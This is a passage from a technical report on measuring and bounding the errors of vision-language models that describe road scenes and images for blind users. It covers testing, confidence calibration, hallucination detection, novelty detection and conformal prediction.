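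The saving depends on P being right. If workers kneel behind barrels in one scene in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error. The simulated images also have to cause the same model errors as real ones. The most serious problem is that a hazard the simulator never produces adds nothing to the total, so omitting it makes the system look safer.

Dietterich reports results that Moss and colleagues published in 2024 for a runway detector. Their program learns where the detector tends to fail. It then picks new tests from likely situations where its predictions are still uncertain, from the edges of known failure regions, and from inside those regions. Of the tests it picked, 57.2 percent fell in failure regions, compared with 0.6 percent of random tests. The detector's estimated chance of failure was 5.8 in 1,000.

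That makes the search almost a hundred times as efficient. But a failure rate of about one in 170 isn't rare, and a few thousand random simulations would have measured it well enough. So the result doesn't show that the method can establish a rate of one in a billion, where any error in P or in the simulated pictures would matter far more.

### Testing a list of scenarios

Testers can also list difficult situations and check each one, as the researchers did when they drove cars at dummies in reflective strips. A program can help them look for worse ones. Dietterich describes AdvSim, which starts with a recorded drive and changes how nearby vehicles move. It simulates what the car's laser sensor would detect, runs the driving system and keeps the version with the worst outcome. Collisions rose by 376 percent, then fell to 17.7 percent of cases after the developers retrained the system on the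 original data and the new cases.

These percentages are not accident rates, because AdvSim searches for dangerous situations and, as Dietterich notes, causes far more collisions than normal driving would. It also changes only movement, so it wouldn't find the reflective strips.

To get a failure rate from scenarios, the deployer needs to know how often each occurs and how much of real driving the list leaves out:

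failure rate ≤ sum of (scenario's share × its failure rate) + share not on the list

The last term assumes that the system fails in every encounter the testers didn't list. If the list covers 99.9 percent of encounters, the calculation can't show a failure rate below one in 1,000, however well the system does on the list. A deployer who wants to claim a lower rate needs evidence that unlisted encounters are mostly harmless. Scenario tests are far more useful for finding faults than for showing that few remain.

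### Starting with something besides test results

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as that its design is simple, that similar products have worked well, or that someone has proved part of it correct. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to use this knowledge without overstating it. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some value x. The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs compatible with that statement and updates it with the test results.

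If c is the initial confidence that the rate is at most x, and the assessor wants to show that it is at most a higher value u, then after t hours without a failure the confidence is at least

c × e^(−xt) ÷ [c × e^(−xt) + (1 − c) × e^(−ut)]

Suppose that, before testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the rate of dangerous errors is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour and wants 95 percent confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁸. This requires 83 million failure-free hours, whereas the rule of three requires 300 million. The prior belief reduces the testing by nearly three-quarters, but one vehicle would still need to drive for 9,500 years. If the assessor wants more confidence in 10⁻⁹ itself, the target rate is the same as the rate in the prior belief, and confidence stays at 90 percent no matter how long the test lasts.

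So nearly all the assurance has to come from the initial belief, and it is hard to see what could justify 90 percent confidence in such a low rate for a vision-language model. Nobody can prove that a network will recognise a kneeling worker, because nobody can define exactly what one looks like in pixels. A good record with earlier products doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has met its target in all of n previous products, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so reaching 90 percent takes eight successes. Each of those eight products would have needed an enormous amount of failure-free use before anyone could count it as a success.

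### Starting small

A deployer can also gather some of the evidence from real use while limiting the harm that errors could cause. It might begin with ten vehicles on quiet streets, each with a safety driver, and add more as the hours without a dangerous error accumulate. Lohn notes that regulators have allowed self-driving cars on the roads in limited numbers and places, and that this approach suits cars better than nuclear plants, where a single failure could do far more damage.

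A rough guide to how fast to expand is the formula T ÷ (T + t), which estimates the chance of getting through the next t hours without a dangerous failure after T hours without one. After a million such hours, an observer with no other information should put that chance at 91 percent for the next 100,000 hours, 50 percent for the next million, and 9 percent for the next ten million. A deployer that multiplies its fleet by ten after every year without a dangerous failure should therefore expect one fairly soon.

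These figures hold only if conditions stay the same, so results from a million hours on quiet streets can't be applied to a motorway. They also depend on the deployer noticing every failure. If a description omits a worker and the vehicle happens to pass him safely, the deployer may see nothing unusual in the log.

Near misses would provide evidence sooner because they are more common than collisions, but a machine can misjudge them too. Dietterich describes a pedestrian who sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car calculates that it kept the required two metres and records no problem. He proposes having the software work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, but in 2025 he was offering this as a thesis topic.

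### When the supplier retrains the model

This evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Training the model on new images can change weights throughout the network, so correcting how it describes workers in reflective gear might affect how it describes children. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount, and that the only apparent way to be confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

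Frequent updates therefore limit what road experience can show. Suppose a deployer runs 1,000 vehicles day and night and receives a new version every month. Each version runs for about 730,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about four dangerous failures per million hours, which is within the band for SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the deployer would have to keep the same version for more than four months. But in Frueh's article, Dietterich recommends retraining and revalidating a system when it meets something new, and a deployer that refuses updates keeps the faults it already knows about.

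Some of the old evidence can be rescued. Each time the new model fails in an encounter, either the old model failed there too or the two models disagreed, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

The deployer can run the old and new versions on recorded encounters and compare their descriptions of people and signs. Comparing two texts takes much less work than checking each against its image. If the versions agree in 300,000 independent encounters, the new one's failure rate is at most about one in 100,000 higher than the old one's, with 95 percent confidence. The recordings have to represent current conditions and exclude images used in the retraining, which the new model may have memorised. A person has to check the image for each disagreement, because the new version may have corrected an error that the supplier set out to fix.

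## Does the model's confidence show which descriptions are wrong?

A high error rate would matter less if the system could flag the descriptions that are probably wrong. For this purpose, many systems attach a number, the *confidence score*, to each answer. For example, the software in Baltimore County allegedly gave a bag of crisps a 90 percent probability of being a firearm. A useful score is lower for wrong descriptions than for right ones. There are several ways to compute a score for a vision-language model, and some work much better than others.

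### Where the number comes from

The cheapest source is the probability that the model gives each word as it writes. The product of these probabilities falls as a description gets longer. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. Evaluators therefore often use an average, such as the geometric mean in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025):

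score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging the word probabilities removes most of the effect of length, but it can hide one doubtful word. If 19 words of a description each have a probability of 0.99 and the word read from a sign has 0.5, the ordinary average is still 0.97.

A program can also prompt the model to give the probability that its answer is right, as a percentage. This works even with commercial models whose suppliers don't disclose word probabilities. But the model generates the percentage as text, by the same process it uses to generate the answer.

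Another method is to put the same request to the model several times, picking words at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. If eight out of ten answers give the sign as STOP, the score is 0.8. Whole descriptions rarely match word for word, so *semantic entropy* first groups those with the same meaning. If f is the share of answers in each group, then

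semantic entropy = −(sum of f × ln f)

This is 0 when all ten answers agree and 0.5 when they split eight to two. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) found that such methods did slightly better than word probabilities on some datasets but took much more computing, because the model has to answer many times.

Researchers with access to the inside of the model can use its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it turns an image into words. They collect the activations for many claims and train a small classifier, or *probe*, to separate true claims from false ones.

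Finally, a second model can compare the finished text with the image. This might be another large vision-language model or a smaller network like CLIP. Wang and Lai instead reused the original model. They asked it about each object in its caption ("Is there a truck in this image?") and read the probability of "yes". They left the caption out of the question because including it made the answers slightly less reliable.

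### A different word or a different scene

A low word probability can mean that the scene is unclear, or only that there are several good ways to describe it. Suppose the model starts a sentence with "A" and gives the next word a probability of 0.40 for "worker", 0.35 for "man" and 0.20 for "person", all of which would be true. Later in the sentence, it gives "SLOW" 0.90 and "STOP" 0.08. A filter that removed words with a probability below 0.5 would delete "worker" and keep "SLOW", although only "SLOW" could send the vehicle into a closed lane if it were wrong.

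*Claim-conditioned probability* tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. As *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) explains, a language program sorts the likely alternatives for each word into those that agree with the claim and those that contradict it. The score for a word is then

probability of agreeing alternatives ÷ probability of agreeing and contradicting alternatives

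In the example, this gives 1 for "worker" and 0.90 ÷ 0.98 = 0.92 for "SLOW", which is the right order. Semantic entropy has a similar effect because it can group "a man holds a sign" with "a worker holds a sign".

Neither method turns the probability of a caption into the probability that it is true. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 100 percent among a fixed list of labels, only one of which is right. The number of possible captions is unlimited, and many can be right at once, so a true caption can have a tiny probability.

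### Does 80 percent mean 80 percent?

A model has good *calibration* if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the claims to which it gives 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be true. Evaluators check this by sorting claims into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy, as in this invented example of 1,000 claims:

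| Confidence | Claims | True claims | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of claims in each group:

ECE = 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.5 points

A model's average confidence can be close to its average accuracy even when its highest scores are far too high. *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, an undated article, describes a test of four object-recognition systems from Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Google on 1,208 new household photographs. Their average confidence was 46 percent and their average accuracy was 44 percent. But for labels with at least 80 percent confidence, average confidence was 90 percent and average accuracy was 63 percent.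 The researchers measured accuracy by asking people how many others would give the same label, so a correct but unusual label would have lowered the figure. Even so, a deployer who acted only on confident labels would have had far more errors than expected from the scores.

A model can also be well calibrated overall but overconfident on one slice of the data. Suppose it gives 95 percent confidence to each of 1,000 claims about road signs. By day, 790 of 800 claims are true, and at night, 160 of 200 are. In total, 950 are true, so the ECE is zero, even though only 80 percent of the night claims are true. Calculating the ECE for night scenes alone would reveal the problem.

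### Always answering "95 percent"

The model in that example is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't distinguish true claims from false ones because they are all the same. Any model that is right 95 percent of the time could achieve this by always reporting 95 percent confidence. Evaluators measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones with the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random or constant scores give 0.5.

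Real models can come close to the constant score. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) had two small open models name the dish in each of 100 photographs by choosing from four options. The models were tested on both the originals and versions degraded in 18 ways, such as blur or glare. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90 percent in every condition. The other model, SmolVLM, hardly ever gave a percentage.

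Qwen's word probabilities were much more informative than its stated confidence. Under strong glare, Qwen got 13 photographs wrong, and the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for average word probability. Qwen got only one of the clean photographs wrong, so the AUROCs there, 0.49 and 0.92, mostly reflect where that one answer ranked. The ECE was low for both scores in most conditions, so it would have given a buyer no reason to prefer either.

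In severe darkness, accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, slightly below chance, but stated confidence fell by only three points and average word probability by six. Ferdous also tried *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that makes all scores more or less extreme by a factor fitted on test data. Fitting it on clean photographs almost eliminated the ECE for those photographs but raised it from 65 to 76 points in the dark. He recommends checking each image's quality before giving it to the model.

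These models are small and date from 2024, and naming a dish is much easier than describing a street. But newer work has also found problems with stated confidence. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, report that a vision-language model's stated confidence depends very little on the reasoning it has just written. A model can write that it should recheck, arrive at the wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training a model for better calibration can make this worse, and neither ECE nor AUROC detects it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning makes these models overconfident. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains them to give separate confidence scores for what is in the picture and for the reasoning about it, because one combined score can hide uncertainty about the picture.

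### Leaving out the doubtful claims

A deployer can use a confidence score for *selective prediction*, in which the system makes a claim only if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. The *answer rate*, which many papers call "coverage", is the share of claims on which the system does not abstain. In the invented table above, making all 1,000 claims gives an error rate of 18.5 percent. Dropping the group with 60 percent confidence lowers the answer rate to 90 percent and the error rate to 15 percent. Keeping only the group with 95 percent confidence lowers the answer rate to 60 percent and the error rate to 10 percent.

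When the error rate is plotted against the answer rate for every threshold, a good confidence score produces a curve that drops steeply as soon as the system starts to abstain. The curve stays flat if the score is useless, because the system then abstains on true and false claims alike. The error rate is hard to measure at low answer rates, where few accepted answers remain. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate based on fewer than 50 accepted answers. Even 50 accepted answers without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of about 6 percent. Conformal prediction, covered in the next section, can be used to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee.

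Some of the best recent results for detecting errors in descriptions come from asking the model again. On two collections of photographs, COCO and AMBER, Wang and Lai's yes-or-no question separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. However, the scale of the raw probabilities differs between models. To reject the least certain 35 percent of objects, the threshold had to be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so a "yes" with a probability of 0.999 would be accepted from the first model but rejected from the second.

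Wang and Lai's system for blocking doubtful objects combines this question with a probe that they trained without human labels. The table shows how its milder settings compare with the strictest one for Qwen3-VL-8B, on 500 COCO photographs and again without the counting program's miscounts:

| Share of objects refused | Hallucinated objects left | Real objects named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 313 | 1,212 |
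| 20% | 67 | 1,173 |
| 28% | 38 | 1,113 |
| 35% | 14 | 1,027 |

The first step removes 246 hallucinations but also 39 real objects. The last step removes only 24 more hallucinations, along with 86 real objects. At the 20 percent setting, the yes-or-no question alone left 84 hallucinations, so most of the benefit came from the question and a little from the probe.

An AUROC of 0.95 is high but still leaves many errors by the standards of safety engineering. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a system could withhold 85 percent of the false claims, but it would also withhold 10 percent of the true ones. For a model with 95 percent claim accuracy, the error rate among the remaining claims would fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

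Sarkar and colleagues tested selective prediction on whole captions, using a separate program to check them. The program finds similar pictures in a collection of about 15 million captioned images, averages the vectors of their captions and compares the average with the new caption. It also replaces nouns in the new caption, for example "sign" with "shovel", to see whether the original fits clearly better.

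For captions of COCO photographs by Qwen-2.5-VL (7B), the average error rate over all answer rates was 6.6 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for a simple similarity score. But an "error" here meant a caption that did not match the reference captions closely enough on a version of CIDEr. With METEOR, another word-matching score, the rates were 16.2 and 20.4 percent. On chest X-rays, the CIDEr-based error rate was 25.2 percent with the general image collection and 12.6 percent with a medical network and a collection of X-rays. The operator of the roadworks vehicle would probably need a collection of roadworks images.

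A bigger problem for the vehicle is that these scores cover only what the model wrote, so a description that omits a worker can still score high throughout. Withholding a true claim can also create a new omission. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) splits a response into single claims and decides separately whether to keep each one, so the system at least doesn't discard a correct report of a worker because a claim about a truck is doubtful.

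To get a score for a possible omission, the deployer has to ask the model about it, for example "Is there a person on the road?" The deployer can then set a low threshold for people and a high one for vest colours. Wang and Lai asked only about objects that the model had already mentioned, so their AUROC does not show how well such questions would find objects it had missed.

### Hallucination detectors on new data

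A threshold or a probe that works on one set of images may work less well on another. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) presents a detector for this task and compares it with an older one, DHCP. The researchers trained each on one dataset and tested it on another, using POPE and Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs:

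| Model that produced the answers | Trained on, tested on | DHCP | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, VOC | 0.778 | 0.867 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VOC, POPE | 0.659 | 0.748 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | POPE, VOC | 0.789 | 0.826 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | VOC, POPE | 0.718 | 0.755 |

The numbers are AUROCs, so higher is better. The new detector scores higher in every row but is far from perfect. On AMBER, it scored lowest (0.664) on relations between objects, which would include whether a worker is beside the lane or in it.

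*UHP Detection* (2026) compared detectors trained and tested on the same dataset with detectors trained on a different one. All 18 scores it reports were lower on the unfamiliar dataset, by 0.1 to 15 points out of 100.

Studies of text-only language models disagree about how much accuracy hallucination detectors lose outside their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors based on activations were close to guessing on such data. But *TriLens* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.848 on new datasets, compared with 0.907 on familiar ones. Some detectors evidently transfer well enough to be useful, but a deployer still has to test them on its own scenes, because all these datasets are more like each other than like a dark road with a worker in reflective strips.

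In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine general confidence methods and five designed for images on nine vision-language models. They blurred, darkened or partly covered pictures and made similar changes to questions, then checked whether the uncertainty score rose most when the model began to hallucinate. They found only a weak link between the two. Some methods that seemed to detect uncertain cases may have been responding to the length of the answer, which would be little help when descriptions have a fixed length.

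### Things the model has never seen

*Novelty detection* checks whether an input is unlike the training data, whatever answer the model gives. Dietterich's group needed it for a program that identified freshwater insects. The program learned 54 kinds and was about 90 percent accurate on them (Dietterich, 2024, *AI in Open Worlds*). But the United States has about 1,200 species, stream samples also contain leaves and rubbish, and the program gave everything one of its 54 names. In 2011 the group estimated that, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, a detector would miss 20 percent of new kinds and raise false alarms for 20 percent of known ones, so the program was not usable in the field.

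When the network's strongest raw score for any known category is low, the object may belong to a new category. In an experiment with 80 known and 20 new categories of object, this score detected new categories with an AUROC of 0.72. Two more complex methods, which measure how far a new image's vector lies from those of the training images, did no better than guessing. In other experiments, the raw score's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

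Dietterich explains that the network detects the absence of familiar features instead of the presence of new ones. A network trained on other animals classes an elephant as new because the elephant's head activates few of the features it has learned, not because it detects the trunk and tusks. The network would therefore class an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant, and it may class a partly hidden familiar object as new. At the roadworks, it might class a worker carrying a long pipe across the lane as an ordinary worker and raise a false alarm about a half-hidden truck.

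Larger models should help detect unfamiliar objects, because their training data include far more kinds of object. They may have features that distinguish a one-wheeled electric board from a skateboard even if no training image showed a one-wheeled board. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, credits such models with major improvements in anomaly detection but adds that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty". One reason is that an encoder can give an unfamiliar object almost the same vector as a familiar one.

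### A guarantee for unseen categories

A weaker guarantee is possible. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) showed how to detect a chosen share of objects from new categories, which they call aliens, without labelled examples of any. The method needs a clean set of images that contains only known categories, an unlabelled mixed set from the place of use, and an upper limit on the share of aliens in the mixed set.

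Any novelty detector then gives every image in both sets a score. If α is the share of aliens, then for any threshold

share of mixed set below it = (1 − α) × share of clean set below it + α × share of aliens below it

Everything except the last share is known or measurable, so the researchers can solve for it:

share of aliens below it = [share of mixed set below it − (1 − α) × share of clean set below it] ÷ α

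Suppose 10 percent of the images in the mixed set are aliens. If 81.5 percent of the mixed set and 90 percent of the clean set fall below some threshold, the share of aliens below it is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.90) ÷ 0.1, or 5 percent. Raising an alarm for every image above this threshold catches 95 percent of aliens but also flags 10 percent of ordinary images.

Because both sets are finite, the guarantee allows a margin of error and holds with a stated probability. In this example, the theorem requires about 315,000 images in each set to be 95 percent sure of catching at least 90 percent of aliens, with half of the allowed 10 percent miss rate set aside for sampling error. If aliens make up only 1 percent of the mixed set, it requires about 35 million. The experiments showed that the method usually needs fewer images than the theorem requires, but rare aliens still require very large samples.

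If the deployer doesn't know the share of aliens, overestimating it preserves the guarantee, as long as the detector doesn't tend to give aliens lower scores than ordinary images. However, in tests on six standard datasets, overestimating the share by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. The guarantee also holds with a poor detector, but there are more false alarms.

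The most restrictive assumption is that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. If the mixed set contains new kinds of barrier and the next new thing is a worker in reflective strips, the guarantee doesn't cover that worker. Liu and colleagues also exclude adversaries, who could choose an object because it evades the detector. With a vision-language model, the deployer also can't easily assemble a clean set, because few people outside the supplier know which objects its training images contained.

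### When the user can't see the picture

For a blind user, the wording of a description may be the only sign that it could be wrong. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) found that blind people trusted automatic captions a lot and tended to imagine details that would explain a mismatch between a caption and its post. In an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, participants were more likely to blame the caption when it emphasised the chance of being wrong than when it emphasised the chance of being right. "A 20 percent chance of error" therefore seems to encourage more doubt than "80 percent sure", although both express the same score.

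Expressing more doubt helps only if the doubt is attached to the descriptions that are incorrect. An app that adds "this may be wrong" to every description, like a model that always gives its confidence as 95 percent, doesn't show which ones are incorrect. Users would have to distrust all the app's descriptions equally or learn to ignore the warning.

Later studies have looked less at wording and more at how people decide what to believe. In the diary study *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), blind and low-vision people rated their satisfaction with an app at 4.15 out of 5 but their trust in its descriptions at 3.75. Participants in *SceneScout* (2025), which describes street photographs so that blind people can preview a route, trusted descriptions more when they matched places they knew. One participant said they trusted nothing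 until they had touched the pedestrian signal.

Exploring an image by touch can also make people question its description before they go out. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) found that blind people who explored an image this way, in layers of detail, became more sceptical of AI errors than those who read a caption. The paper also warns that blind users sometimes treat AI as more authoritative than it is.

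Some users check descriptions in ways that resemble the researchers' methods. A participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) asked about colours several times to see whether the answers agreed. Others compared several AI tools, and for medicine labels they preferred a sighted person or more than one tool. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) uses the same idea, showing users how descriptions of one image differ. Disagreement is a good reason to doubt a description, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is correct, because a hard image can lead to the same mistake every time.

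Even with a reliable warning, a user may not know what to do next. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that blind people often can't tell a bad photograph from a bad prediction and tend to blame themselves. Current confidence scores don't separate the causes of errors well either. When Wang and colleagues tested them on photographs and questions from blind people, semantic entropy with Qwen2.5-VL-7B distinguished clean cases both from those with a poor photograph (AUROC 0.85) and from those with an unclear question (0.89). A user who sees a high value therefore knows that something is probably wrong, but not whether to take another picture or ask a different question.

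## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a description?

A deployer can use confidence scores to rank claims by how doubtful they are, but still needs a way to set the threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a chosen level. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. That suits vision-language models, because nobody can predict in detail how they will behave. But the guarantee holds only on average, and only for the kind of error the deployer decided to count.

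### A threshold from 199 scenes

The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*, in which the deployer sets some labelled data aside for choosing the threshold. Suppose the roadworks vehicle asks its model what a worker's sign reads, the possible answers are STOP, SLOW, blank and unreadable, and the deployer accepts an error level of 5 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give steps that work out as follows:

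1. The deployer chooses a score that is high when an answer fits badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. It collects a *calibration set*, here 199 scenes that the model has never seen and for which people have recorded the right answer. It calculates the score of the right answer in each scene.
3. It sorts the 199 scores. With n scenes and an error level α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 200 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.
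4. For each new scene, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 190th smallest score is 0.95, the system returns the set of answers with a probability of at least 0.05. When the model gives SLOW 0.90 and STOP 0.08, the set contains both. The vehicle can then stop to be safe, and some robots ask a person for help when the set contains several answers. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to multiple-choice questions about images.

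### Why the 190th score works

The theorem gives a lower and an upper limit for *coverage*, the probability that the set contains the right answer:

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 199 scenes and an error level of 5 percent, coverage is between 95 and 95.5 percent. The upper limit also requires a rule for breaking ties between scores.

The proof depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the 199 calibration scenes and the new scene would not change the probability of any result. Independent scenes from the same source have this property. The right answer's score in the new scene is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 200. It has a 95% chance (190 in 200) of having a rank of 190 or less, which puts it at or below the threshold.

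This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even for a terrible model, though such a model produces large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the set is a random sample of answers large enough to include the right one as often as promised. For the sign, this would usually be all four answers. Even a good model's sets can be unstable. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, show that slightly different versions of one model can produce different sets for the same picture. They reduce this instability by ranking an answer lower when its score varies a lot between versions.

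The 95 percent is an average over new scenes and over all the calibration sets the deployer might have collected. In practice the deployer collects only one, which may happen to contain easy scenes. With 199 scenes, nine in ten calibration sets give coverage between about 92 and 97 percent. With 1,999 scenes, the range narrows to about 94.2 to 95.8 percent. Coverage can also be much lower for one kind of scene than for another, a problem discussed in the next section.

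### Limiting the average loss

Some errors are a matter of degree. A system might report three of the four workers in a scene, for example. *Conformal risk control* extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of workers that the system fails to report. The system needs a setting that the deployer can make more cautious, and the loss must never rise as it does so. The deployer then picks the least cautious setting for which

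(sum of the losses in the calibration scenes + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the new scene as if it had the worst possible loss. Under exchangeability, the expected loss in the new scene is then at most α. With 199 scenes and a 5 percent level, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If the loss is 1 when the set leaves out the right answer and 0 otherwise, at most nine scenes can have scores above the threshold, so the threshold is again the 190th smallest score.

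### Deleting doubtful claims

Nobody can list every possible description of a scene, so a system can't return a set of descriptions in the same way. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) address this for text with a method that "backs off" from what the model wrote by removing unreliable claims. The shorter text is compatible with more situations, so it works like a larger set. For example, "A worker is holding a sign" is true whether the sign reads STOP or SLOW. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains, the aim is for every remaining claim to follow from the truth.

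To apply this to images, a program splits each description into claims and scores how well each one fits the picture. Here a higher score means a better fit. For each calibration scene, the deployer finds the highest score that any false claim received, because deleting every claim up to and including that score leaves only true ones. The threshold is again the 190th smallest of these 199 scores. The system then deletes every claim in a new description that scores at or below the threshold. On average, at least 95 percent of the resulting descriptions contain no false claim.

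For example, suppose the threshold is 0.94, the false claim "the sign reads SLOW" scores 0.90, and the true claim "the vest is orange" scores 0.92. The system deletes both claims. The control program receives a description that includes a worker holding a sign but not what the sign reads, so it should stop the vehicle.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, built a system of this kind called ConfLVLM. They had four models describe 500 COCO photographs, then randomly split the photographs 50 times into 400 for calibration and 100 for testing. GPT-4o labelled each claim true or false. For LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model, scores from CLIP performed best. At an error level of 10 percent, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with at least one false claim fell from 87.8 to 10.2 percent. They call this the error rate of claims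 in the abstract, but their results show that it is the rate for whole descriptions.

The filter deleted 95 percent of LLaVA's false claims, but about two-thirds of the claims it deleted were true. The published results imply that it kept only about one in ten of LLaVA's claims. With GPT-4o-mini, which made far fewer errors, about 95 percent of the deleted claims were true.

ConfLVLM's guarantee also counts an empty description as error-free. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports that ConfLVLM emptied 57 percent of LLaVA's descriptions at this setting. About 24 percent of the remaining descriptions contained a false claim, so someone who reads only those would find errors more than twice as often as the 10 percent level suggests.

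A deployer can keep more text by tolerating some errors. ConfLVLM adds 3 to a description's loss for each invented or misidentified object and 1 for each error of any other kind, then limits how often the total exceeds a chosen tolerance. Before filtering, three-quarters of the descriptions by Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had at least ten claims. With a tolerance of 3, the median description had four left. But reading a STOP sign as SLOW would probably add only 1, so even the smallest tolerance would allow it. A deployer would have to replace these weights with ones that reflect the harm each error could do.

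### A better score keeps more text

IntroConformal replaces CLIP with the model that wrote the description. It asks the model whether each claim about the picture is true and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score, much as Wang and Lai did for single objects. On ConfLVLM's photographs and labels, this raised the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5's claims from 0.63 to 0.82.

As a result, the share of empty descriptions fell from 57 to 25 percent, and the filter kept roughly one claim in five. Of the 100 test descriptions, 91 had no false claim left, about the same as with ConfLVLM, but that count includes the 25 empty ones. Of the other 75, nine still contained a false claim, or about one in eight. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, IntroConformal emptied no descriptions, while ConfLVLM emptied 30 percent. However, 88 percent of the claims IntroConformal deleted were true.

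LLaVA falsely wrote that each of the three baseball players in a photograph was holding a bat. The filter deleted this claim because it scored 0.62, below the threshold of 0.94, and kept four true claims. In the description of a pizza picture, it also deleted a true claim about a wine glass that scored 0.927. IntroConformal isn't always better than CLIP. When LLaVA described close-up photographs of birds, cars and dogs, IntroConformal deleted every claim in 78 percent of the descriptions, and ConfLVLM did so in 61 percent.

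IntroConformal also makes a different promise. It limits the average share of false claims in a description, again counting an empty description as zero. Deleting a true claim can raise this share, so the simple rule for conformal risk control doesn't apply. Atabuzzaman and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit for each possible threshold and accept only thresholds that pass:

upper limit = observed share of false claims + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

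Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With 400 photographs and δ = 0.1, the square-root term is 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold passes the 10 percent level only if the observed share is below 4.6 percent. But the program tries up to 20,000 thresholds, and some could pass by luck. Allowing for this raises the guaranteed limit from 10 to 17 percent, so the deployer can be 90 percent confident that the average share of false claims is no more than 17 percent. The shares in the tests on COCO photographs were lower, between 3.6 and 6.5 percent.

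### Looking again before deleting

*Look Again Before You Abstain* measures how many claims a filter must withhold, using 1,440 claims that an object is present in a photograph. To keep false claims below 5 percent of those it let through, a plain filter had to withhold 82 percent of all claims. Half of the claims were false by design, so the test was harder than filtering an ordinary caption. The researchers observed the 82 percent figure with the best threshold for those claims, and guaranteeing the 5 percent limit would require withholding more.

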